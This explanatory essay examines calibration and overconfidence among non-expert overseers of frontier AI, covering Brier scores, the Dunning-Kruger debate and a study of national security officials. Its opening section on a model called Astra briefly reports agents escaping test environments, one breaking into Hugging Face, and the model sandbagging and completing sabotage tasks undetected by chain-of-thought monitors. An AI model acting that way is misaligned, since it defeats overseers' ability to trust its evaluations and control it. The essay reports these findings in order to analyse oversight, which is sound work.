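# Overconfidence and urgency among non-expert overseers of frontier AI

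## Who oversees frontier AI, and what good calibration means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. An overseer is a person or body that can approve, change or stop an AI developer's decision but whose job is not to build the system. Overseers include directors, trustees, legislators and government officials. Most of them could not run or check the safety tests their decisions depend on, and they often have to decide while a rival company or country seems close behind.

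Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, in groups such as students, doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts. Almost no one has measured this directly in the people who oversee frontier AI, so most claims about their confidence are inferences from other groups, and some of those inferences are much more reliable than others.

### The Astra decision

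On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a new model called Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of test results and the opinions of experts. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said government agencies and some AI safety organizations would test the model.

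Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that over three weeks OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times and had once broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, and Astra was not the model that attacked Hugging Face. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

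The safety evidence at release was mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. But it was also harder to monitor. OpenAI watches its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra had more control over that text than Sol did. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the alignment entry in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability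 across settings".

Careful readers could disagree about whether all this describes a safer model with one weakness or a model whose good scores are less reliable than before, since a system that can hide what it is doing can also look well behaved.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for settling such a disagreement. This safety framework is the company's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards must come before training or release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees these decisions and can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to an OpenAI (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Only the committee is an overseer in the strict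 sense, because the advisers and executives work for the company that builds the model. These roles may since have changed, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was on its way.

### Boards, legislators and officials

Company boards and trusts are the overseers closest to a decision like this one. They can ask for the test reports, and some can stop a release. At Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

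Legislators set the duties under which companies make decisions about models that do not exist yet, and seldom rule on a single model. OpenAI, for instance, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has to oversee systemic risk. Government officials apply such rules, advise ministers and presidents, and sometimes test models themselves.

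A "non-expert" here is someone who lacks the skill to check the technical evidence personally, whatever else that person is expert in. A retired general or a former chief executive may know far more than an engineer about crises and institutions, but still be unable to tell whether a test of Astra's monitors was a good one. Some overseers are experts, such as Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who became chair of OpenAI's committee in 2024. But few people could check all of the evidence, because it covers software security, biology and the behavior of the models.

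Non-experts can fairly be expected to know how much they know, but not to get the technical answer right by themselves.

### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of each of many claims, about 80% of those claims prove true. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that applies behavioral science to policy, describes a simple way to measure calibration by asking people questions with known answers, asking how sure they are of each answer, and comparing their confidence with their accuracy. People who know little can still be well calibrated if they report low confidence.

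Suppose a committee member makes 20 claims over some years like "outside testers will not break this safeguard within a month". She is 90% sure of each, but only 14 (70%) prove true, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A calibration curve plots stated probabilities against the share of claims that proved true. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, while hers lies well below it, at a stated probability of 90% and a true share of 70%. Her gap is larger than usual but not extreme, since the Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of several hundred studies in which the average gap was 15 points.

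The Brier score puts a single number on a set of forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Each of the member's 14 true claims adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the six false ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 5.00, and dividing by 20 gives 0.25. She would have scored the same by saying 50% every time. The table compares her forecasts with others she could have made about the same 20 claims.

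| Probabilities stated | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 0.25 |
| 50% for all 20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 20 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten claims (nine true) and 50% for the other ten (five true) | 0.17 |

The last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the bottom one scores better because its probabilities separate claims that are likely to hold from claims that could go either way. Forecasters call this resolution, and it requires knowledge of the subject. A board that gave every model the same 70% would be well calibrated if 70% were the true overall rate, but its forecasts would be of little use because they wouldn't distinguish one model from another.

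Scores like these need a series of forecasts. If the member had a 90% chance of being right on each claim, and the claims were independent, they would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about 1% of the time. They would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so bad luck would be a reasonable explanation for a score of 16. A single ruling tells us almost nothing about calibration. If a director was 90% sure that Astra was safe to release and no disaster follows, the director could have been well calibrated or recklessly overconfident.

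Good calibration seems to depend heavily on feedback. The Behavioural Insights Team compares physicians with weather forecasters. Nine physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 diagnoses, and when they were 80% sure, they were right about 20% of the time. When American weather forecasters predicted an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The forecasters make thousands of predictions and learn within hours whether each was right, while the physicians wait much longer. Overseers of frontier AI look more like the physicians, and they are worse off when they block a release, because nobody finds out what it would have done.

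### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted research on overconfidence into three kinds of error. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are right. Researchers measure it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the true answer less than half the time, while *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, puts the worst results at about half.

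Moore and Healy found that overestimating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to others tend not to occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than everyone else. On easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by missing information, without assuming vanity. Suppose a student expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard, and she and all her classmates score two. She senses that it went badly and guesses that she scored three. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, perhaps four. She therefore overestimates her own score while wrongly believing that she did worse than her classmates.

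Judging a frontier model is extremely hard. If the pattern carries over to this task, a typical non-expert director would overestimate her own grasp of the safety evidence while suspecting that other boards understand it better. Her modesty about how she compares with others would not keep her from being overconfident about what she understands. This prediction is tentative because it comes mostly from quizzes.

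The same separation limits what a given study can prove. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that most people think they drive better than average, which is overplacement, but this is not evidence that overestimation led an executive into a disastrous merger. Likewise, a survey in which directors rate themselves above their peers on AI would not show whether they are too sure about a particular model. In a conference poster comparing baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guesses about weight, Li (2024) found that a person's overestimation and overplacement were unstable across tasks. Overprecision might be more stable, depending on how the researcher asks about it.

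The most common test of overconfidence cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. In this test, people answer one question at a time and say how sure they are of each answer. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted used this design. The committee member with her 20 claims took a test of this kind, so her result shows too much confidence but not whether she overrates her ability or her certainty. To tell them apart, one would also have to ask her how many of the 20 she expected to get right and how sure she was of that total.

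### What an overseer can misjudge

An overseer in the Astra case could have misjudged what the system could do. That judgment mattered a great deal because the Preparedness Framework sets different duties for different levels of capability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

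How dangerous the system is depends on its safeguards and users as well as its abilities. The same skill at finding security flaws does less harm behind good safeguards, and it helps people who repair software. A director could be right that Astra was Critical but badly wrong about whether its monitors would catch an attack. Even experts disagree about the danger. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a field without a stable scientific consensus, and point out that there is no relevant historical record for estimating the probability of a risk such as loss of control.

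Competitive urgency is the pressure to decide sooner because one believes a rival company or country is close behind or ahead. That belief can be as badly calibrated as any other. Moore and Healy mention negotiation experiments in which a deadline applied to both sides, yet the buyer and the seller each expected it to hurt their own side and help the other. A board that thinks a safety delay will hurt its own company more than the same delay would hurt a competitor could be making this mistake, though the experiments tested negotiators and not boards.

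Risk tolerance is a value, so it cannot be miscalibrated, though it can be selfish, inconsistent, or unfair to the people who bear the danger. If two directors both put the chance of a serious incident at 2%, and one votes to release while the other votes to wait, they agree about the facts but differ about how much risk is worth taking. Someone could score the 2% estimate alongside enough other forecasts, but could not score the votes this way.

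Risk managers keep the two apart by first estimating likelihood and severity, then comparing the result with a limit set beforehand. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies mostly apply their own thresholds. OpenAI has two, and neither is more accurate than the other. In its Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with the law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

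In practice, estimates and value judgments get mixed. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group's task is to recommend whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", which involves both. OpenAI also treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. That is a sensible margin of safety, but "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5% or 60%. The August statement therefore can't be given a Brier score, even though OpenAI later concluded that Astra was Critical.

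Overconfidence can make an overseer too lenient or too strict. An overseer who is too sure that a model is safe may approve it hastily. One who is too sure that it is dangerous may ban it needlessly, which in the case of a model like Astra would stop defenders from using it to find holes in their own systems. An overseer who is too sure that there is plenty of time may delay safeguards or a law until after the harm has happened.

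Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, give a case of complacent delay from the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, US President Donald Trump said that the virus was "totally under control". Moore and Bazerman argue that leaders who are too sure of their own judgment see less need for advisers and experts, which would make overconfidence most harmful in people who depend on advice. They contrast Trump with the leaders of Taiwan and New Zealand, who imposed strict measures quickly and on expert advice, so speed alone is no sign of overconfidence. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Moore and Bazerman chose their cases after the outcomes were known. Collins complains that stories about overconfident leaders rarely include a measurement taken before the leader failed. Trump also told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked to play the threat down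 to avoid a panic. At least some of his confidence was therefore feigned, and a politician's public assurances are poor evidence of the probability he would have given if asked.

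## Are the least skilled the most overconfident? The Dunning-Kruger experiments

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate their performance the most. It is the usual basis for assuming that the overseers who know least about AI will also be the most confident. According to the University of Bath, hundreds of studies have found the same pattern since the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999. But psychologists disagree about its cause, and several of them think it reveals very little about how well unskilled people know their own limits.

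### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested four groups of Cornell students. For the humor test, 65 students rated 30 jokes and scored well if their ratings matched those of professional comedians. For logic, 45 students answered 20 questions from a guide to the law school admissions test. Another 84 took a 20-question grammar test, and 140 tried ten puzzles in which they chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. All of them estimated their percentile, the share of fellow students they were better than. Everyone except the humor group also guessed how many answers they had got right. The table covers the students who scored in the bottom quarter on each test.

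| Test | Actual percentile | Percentile they gave their own ability | Right answers they believed they had | Right answers they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 12th | 58th | not asked | not applicable |
| Logic | 12th | 68th | 14.2 of 20 | 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 10th | 67th | 12.9 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 |
| Card puzzles | 13th | 55th | 5.5 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |

On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Students in the top quarter rated themselves too low. On the grammar test, they scored at the 89th percentile but guessed that their score was at the 70th. But they were almost right about how many questions they had answered correctly, so their mistake was mainly to assume that other people had done well too.

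Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that the skill a person needs to do a task is often the same skill she needs to judge whether she has done it well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. Psychologists call this ability to judge one's own performance "metacognition".

To test the explanation, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst students back a few weeks after the grammar test to grade five other students' papers. The grades the worst students gave followed the true scores less closely, with an average correlation of 0.37 against 0.66 for the best students. Everyone then looked at their own test again. The best students raised their estimate of their rank, but the worst students did not lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work.

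After students took the card-puzzle test, Kruger and Dunning gave half of them a short training packet on how to solve the puzzles, then had all of them rate themselves again. Bottom-quarter students who got the packet lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0. Those in the bottom quarter who did an unrelated task instead raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. This is the best evidence in the paper for the explanation, because the training changed the students' skill but not the answers they were rating.

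Kruger and Dunning's claim was narrower than its popular version. They used "incompetent" to mean less competent than one's peers at a particular task, and the peers were all students at a selective university. They never compared laypeople with specialists. They also thought that people need some knowledge of a task before they can overrate themselves at it, since most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. By that reasoning, a director given the code of an AI system would probably realize that she couldn't judge it. A readable summary of the safety tests might be more dangerous, because she would understand enough to form an opinion.

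### How luck can produce the same graph

A simple example shows how the pattern can arise when nobody lacks insight. Suppose 16 people take a 20-question test. Four are skilled enough to score 8 on an average day, four to score 10, four to score 12 and four to score 14. Luck also matters, because some people happen to get questions that suit them. In each group of four, luck changes one person's score by −4, one by −1, one by +1 and one by +4.

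Before the test, everyone predicts a score two points above their true skill. The average prediction is therefore 13, while the average score is 11, so the typical person expects to do better than average. But everyone is equally overconfident, so the weak know their own skill exactly as well as the strong do.

Now sort the 16 people by their scores, as Kruger and Dunning did.

| Group | Average skill | Average score | Average prediction | Apparent overestimate |
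|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four scores | 9.5 | 6.25 | 11.5 | +5.25 |
| Middle eight scores | 11 | 11 | 13 | +2 |
| Highest four scores | 12.5 | 15.75 | 14.5 | −1.25 |

The lowest scorers look very overconfident and the highest scorers look modest because scores depend partly on luck. Three of the four lowest scorers had the worst possible luck, including one with a skill of 12 who scored 8. They based their predictions on their skill and could not account for that luck.

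Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People with an extreme result on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly related to it. Regression alone would make the lowest four in the table overestimate by 3.25 points and the highest four underestimate by the same amount. Kruger and Dunning knew about regression in 1999 but argued that it could not fully explain their results, because their bottom students were so much further off than their top students. But if everyone also overestimates themselves by the same amount, the bottom group's error grows and the top group's shrinks. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in 2002, according to *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and De Grip, 2017).

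Feld and his co-authors also give a formula for the size of the illusion:

Bias = −(1 + β) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores)

Here β is the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill. In the example β is zero, and luck accounts for 63% of the variance in scores. An analyst who didn't know this would conclude that each extra point on the test goes with 0.63 points less overconfidence. The 63% share is large but not implausible. If the 16 people took a second test of the same kind, their scores on the two tests would have a correlation of about 0.37. In Krueger and Mueller's study, this correlation was 0.56 for an easy test and 0.17 for a difficult one.

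Even a perfect test would not remove the problem, because regression happens between any two imperfectly correlated measures, such as height and weight (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*). Suppose every student had ignored the test and claimed to be at the 66th percentile, the average self-rating for humor and for logic. The bottom quarter would have been about 54 points too high and the top quarter about 21 points too low, even though the weak students had no less insight than the strong ones, since nobody had any.

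Researchers still produce the graph this way. *Choosing Complexity* (2026), an economics experiment, measures overconfidence as the score a person believed she got on a test of abstract patterns minus her actual score. As usual, low scorers overestimated themselves and high scorers underestimated themselves. Because the actual score is used to measure both ability and error, this result can't show whether the less able had less insight.

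### Tests that avoid the problem

One remedy is to measure skill with one test and overconfidence with another, so that bad luck on a single day cannot affect both. Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade four weeks before an exam, and students whose predictions came within a quarter of a point could win a gift voucher. They used the students' first-year grades to correct for luck on the exam. The weaker students were still more overconfident than the stronger ones, but the difference was significantly smaller than under the usual method. This supports the Dunning-Kruger effect, although the evidence comes from 75 students on one course.

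Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two other signs of poor insight. They had 929 members of the public rate their own intelligence and take a difficult test of abstract reasoning. If less able people judge their own intelligence less accurately, their self-ratings should be more widely scattered around the trend relating self-ratings to test scores, and that trend should be a curve. The scatter did not differ significantly with ability, and the trend was almost perfectly straight.

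In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how they had converted the self-ratings to a scale comparable with the test. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reanalysed the data using the conversion Hiller recommended and still found no evidence for the effect. Results for other abilities are mixed. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* compared the scatter in several kinds of intelligence and found that less able people had slightly worse insight into their verbal intelligence, but not into their general, numerical or spatial intelligence.

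These results count against a general law that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill. They are less decisive about particular tasks, because most adults have had years of hints about how intelligent they are, starting with school grades, while a new director may have had no feedback on how well she reads a safety report.

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each. They compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores to find out whether the pattern required any lack of insight among low scorers.

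In the simpler model, people start with a belief about how good they are and revise it according to how the test seemed to go. This is sensible when the evidence is limited, and it keeps everyone's estimate fairly close to where it started. Low scorers who expected to do well therefore overestimate themselves, even if they recognize wrong answers as well as anyone else. This explanation resembles Moore and Healy's for students who do better or worse than they expected.

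The other model adds a difference in insight. Each person has an error rate ε, which is the chance of being mistaken about whether a given answer is right. If P is the chance that the answer is right, then

Chance of believing the answer right = (1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)

Someone who has a 30% chance of answering correctly, and who misjudges whether her answer is right 10% of the time, would believe she was right 34% of the time. With an error rate of 40%, she would believe it 46% of the time. Jansen and her co-authors let the error rate fall as scores rise. In one illustration, it falls from 40% for a person with no correct answers to 10% for a person with a perfect score. This model fitted the data better than one in which everybody had the same error rate, which supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

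But the improvement was small. McIntosh and Della Sala note that when Jansen and her co-authors divided people into quarters by score, as in the famous graph, the two models looked the same. Low scorers seem to be somewhat worse at recognizing their wrong answers, but this explains little of their apparent overconfidence.

### Dunning's reply

Dunning has defended the effect against these criticisms. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), he cites a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Thirty-six failed, but only three of them realized it before watching a video of their own performance, compared with 17 afterward.

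This is alarming evidence that people can fail at a vital skill without noticing, even when they see a recording of themselves. It is weaker evidence that the unskilled are less aware of how they performed than everyone else, because Dunning doesn't report how many of the 59 successful students thought they had passed. If almost the whole class thought so, the successful students could have been right without being any better at judging themselves.

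Dunning also argues that the misjudgments are real whatever their cause. Among more than 1,100 medical students in obstetrics and gynecology, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. In *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts much of the statistical criticism but says it is still useful to know that low scorers overestimate how well they will do. The cause still matters for choosing overseers, because if the errors come mostly from luck and a general tendency toward optimism, replacing the least knowledgeable members of a committee would do little to reduce its overconfidence.

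Dunning and his colleagues asked people how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265, but some people say £200 because they think the money grows by £5 a year. They are quite confident because they are applying a definite rule, even though it is wrong. People who have no rule to apply are more aware that they don't know the answer. McIntosh and Della Sala, who are critics of Dunning, agree that this kind of overconfidence can be genuine.

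Boards might be prone to the same error. A director from another industry may believe that a product is safe once it has passed all its tests, and apply this rule to an AI model with complete confidence. The rule is much less reliable for a model like Astra, which could deliberately underperform in tests without anyone noticing. A director without this rule would have less reason to feel sure.

### The claim that the more able are more overconfident

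Dawson and de Meza (2026) go further than the earlier critics, arguing in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence is a sign of ability. The paper appeared in *Psychological Review*, a leading journal of psychological theory. Chris Dawson is an economist at the University of Bath, and David de Meza is a professor of management at the London School of Economics.

Dawson and de Meza reanalyzed one of the largest modern replications of the original experiments, with several thousand participants. In an article for general readers, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), they explain that the first step is to group people by the score they predicted. In the example of the 16 people, those who predicted 10 scored 8 on average and those who predicted 16 scored 14, so this method correctly shows that both groups were overconfident by two points.

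Sorting people by their predictions can also mislead, because predictions, like scores, contain random error. If everyone had a skill of 11 and their predictions varied at random between 9 and 13, the boldest people would overestimate by two points and the most timid would underestimate by two. Dawson and de Meza therefore used a method that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions. They found that people with high expectations did better on the tests and were also more overconfident.

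This is one analysis, and the article reports the direction of the result but not its size. The result also depends on how an analyst divides the randomness between the scores and the predictions. Assigning more of it to the scores makes able people appear more overconfident, while assigning more to the predictions brings back something like the old pattern. Feld and colleagues corrected for luck differently and found that weaker students were more overconfident. Since careful corrections disagree even about the direction, the link between skill and overconfidence is probably weak or varies by task.

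Dawson and de Meza's explanation starts from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. A person who believes her own exaggerations shows no nervousness. But if everybody exaggerates, it is unclear why anyone should be impressed.

Their answer is that great self-belief is like a peacock's tail, which is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can survive the burden of a large one. A novice driver who thinks he is superb will probably crash, unlike a nearly expert driver with the same belief. Able people also gain more from being noticed, because they can use the opportunities that confidence brings. So they can sustain more confidence, and others have to exaggerate as well to keep up. Nearly everyone is therefore overconfident, but more confident people still tend to be more able.

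Dawson and de Meza add that people's dislike of losses makes them more cautious, which limits the damage from overconfidence. "People talk confidently but act cautiously," de Meza says in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*.

The theory is plausible but goes well beyond what the test scores show. Able people might be overconfident because they have usually succeeded before. Even if the theory is correct, it depends on overconfident people suffering from their own mistakes. A bad driver can be hurt in a crash, but if a director wrongly approves a dangerous model, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Confidence would then be a poorer guide to ability among directors than among drivers.

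### High-status lobbyists

Washington lobbyists are more like the people who oversee AI than students are, and their confidence was a poor guide to their success. *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, by Lyons, McKay and Reifler, used interviews with 776 American lobbyists about 77 policy proposals in agriculture, health, energy and labor. Each lobbyist named up to five proposals that he or she worked on closely, and said how many of the client's or organization's objectives were achieved, from none to all. The researchers compared each answer with what had happened to the proposal and with the average for everyone on the same side.

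Lobbyists claimed to have achieved most or all of their objectives in 69% of the cases they won, and still did so in 32% of the cases where the outcome was the opposite of what they wanted. Some of the losers may have had other goals, such as building relationships for the future, but in 16% of the losing cases the lobbyist claimed to have achieved every objective. The interviewers had promised anonymity, so the lobbyists had less reason to boast than they would with a client.

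High-status lobbyists were the most likely to overrate their success. With other factors held equal, lobbyists near the top of the income range were 15 percentage points more likely to say they had achieved most or all of their objectives than those about two-thirds of the way up. Living in the Washington area and having worked in Congress each added about 5 points. Lobbyists for public interest groups, whose jobs have less prestige, were 11 points less likely to say so. These differences did not match their actual results. Higher-paid lobbyists did not win more often, and those who lived around Washington won slightly less often.

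Lyons and colleagues prefer a social explanation that partly resembles Dawson and de Meza's, in which overconfidence makes people seem more competent, which helps them gain status, and status then makes them more confident. But Dawson and de Meza expect confident people to be more able on average, whereas the lobbyists who had the signs of status linked to higher self-ratings were no more successful than the others.

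The effects are too small to identify an overconfident individual. Lobbyists' activities and personal characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in how they rated themselves relative to their allies. The lobbyists were also describing results they already knew, so the study measures how people claim credit, not how well they forecast. Still, experience in Congress, a kind of expertise, did not prevent them from flattering themselves.

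### What a lack of expertise does predict

A non-expert overseer is likely to be bad at telling good technical work from bad. The weak students in the grammar study had this problem when they graded other people's papers, and a director who knows little about software security would probably have it too. Her forecasts would therefore have poor resolution, though they could still be well calibrated. McIntosh and Della Sala likewise write that the poorest performers may often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures and still not be overconfident.

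Ignorance of AI is therefore a weak reason to expect exceptional overconfidence from a particular legislator or trustee. It is still worth asking where that person's confidence comes from, especially if it comes from a rule that worked in another field. A famous scientist or a former cabinet secretary may be no better calibrated. Most members of important boards already have high status, and if they resemble the lobbyists, they will tend to overrate what they have achieved.

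Differences between individuals may matter more than differences in knowledge. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found that single measures of overconfidence are only modestly related to one another, but together they reveal a trait that is stable over long periods. If so, a committee could have some members who are reliably too sure and others who are not, and their résumés would be a poor way to tell them apart. Testing the members, as researchers have done with national security officials, would be better than relying on self-ratings like those company directors give in surveys.

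## A calibration test of 1,894 national security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested the calibration of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries, though not on questions about AI. Their 63,130 probability judgments are by far the largest public collection of such estimates by people who work in national security. The officials were so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question.

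Like overseers of frontier AI, these officials make important decisions on incomplete information and rarely find out how accurate their judgments were. But they answered Friedman's questions quickly and with little at stake. Two researchers checked forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their daily work and found that the analysts were underconfident. Whether a safety committee would behave more like the officials or the analysts depends on why the two groups differed.

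### The officials and the questions

Friedman recruited the officials through the US National War College, NATO's defense college, and one military college each in Canada and Norway. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a graduate degree at such a college. Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies also send civilians, who made up 27% of the group. Between 2015 and 2023 the colleges ran the survey as part of their core courses, and participants got feedback on their biases in return. More than 90% of most classes took part. Such high participation is rare in research on powerful people, many of whom ignore surveys, so the results describe more than a self-selected few.

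Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Another was that more than thirty countries were taking part in China's Belt and Road Initiative. Friedman could score these answers immediately. A much smaller set of questions concerned the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. None of the questions he quotes is about AI.

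Most officials answered in percentages. They are more used to expressing probability in words at work, so in four rounds Friedman had some of them, chosen at random, answer with terms that US intelligence agencies recommend, such as "likely" and "almost certain".

### How overconfident the officials were

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Their estimates for the two sets of statements differed by 80 percentage points, but the actual rates differed by 25. The officials had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but much less than their estimates implied.

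The Brier score shows how much this cost them. Of the statements held at 90%, 57% were true and added 0.01 each, while 43% were false and added 0.81 each, so the expected score is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

Someone who answered "50%" to the same statements would score 0.25. The table repeats the calculation for other points on the calibration curve. Its last column gives the score the officials would have had with the same knowledge if they had stated the share of statements that were actually true.

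| Probability stated | Share of statements that were true | Expected Brier score | Score if they had stated the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.266 | 0.218 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.310 | 0.248 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.354 | 0.245 |
| 95% | 62% | 0.345 | 0.236 |

Wrong answers are penalized less when they are less extreme, so the average official scored 0.280 overall. Still, 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.25. Someone picking whole percentages from 0 to 100 at random would score 0.335 on average, and 16% of the officials did worse.

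Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain. For a perfectly calibrated group, the figure would be about 50%, because on a test of 30 or 40 questions chance alone would make roughly half the group look slightly too sure.

The officials who gave the most certain answers had the worst Brier scores. They didn't necessarily know the least. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so if two officials know equally little, the more confident one will score worse. Still, an official's certainty was no reason to trust her. Even when officials said a statement had a 0% or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

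Ordinary people did about as badly. Friedman had data from 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one National War College class. Statements they considered 80% likely to be true were true 55% of the time, the same as for the officials. At 95%, the figures were 55% for the public and 62% for the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast international politics, did much better: their 80% and 95% judgments were right 75% and 85% of the time. But they answered different questions, and people who volunteer to make forecasts are hardly typical. The comparison with the public is more informative, and it suggests that a career in national security does little to prevent overconfidence about the subject.

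The result held in all nineteen groups that Friedman tested, with no significant difference between military and civilian officials or between men and women. Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future than on questions of fact, although the future questions may have been harder.

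### A bias toward believing statements

An estimate of 10% is as confident as one of 90%, since it means being 90% sure that the statement is false. Yet the officials were off by 22 points when they said 10% and by 33 points when they said 90%. Besides being too sure in general, they seemed too ready to believe what they read, a tendency Friedman calls a bias toward false positives.

The wording of the questions could have created this pattern by accident, if too many of the plausible-sounding statements happened to be false. Friedman therefore wrote some questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one at random. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 questions,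 they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. Officials therefore rated a statement about five percentage points more likely simply because it was the version they were shown.

One possible reason is that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false. Another is that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. Friedman's remedy for both is to estimate several possibilities side by side. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. The analysts might have been less sure if they had also estimated the chance that the tubes were for rockets. Careful work may also weaken the bias. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments in which British analysts showed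 little confirmation bias, the related habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes.

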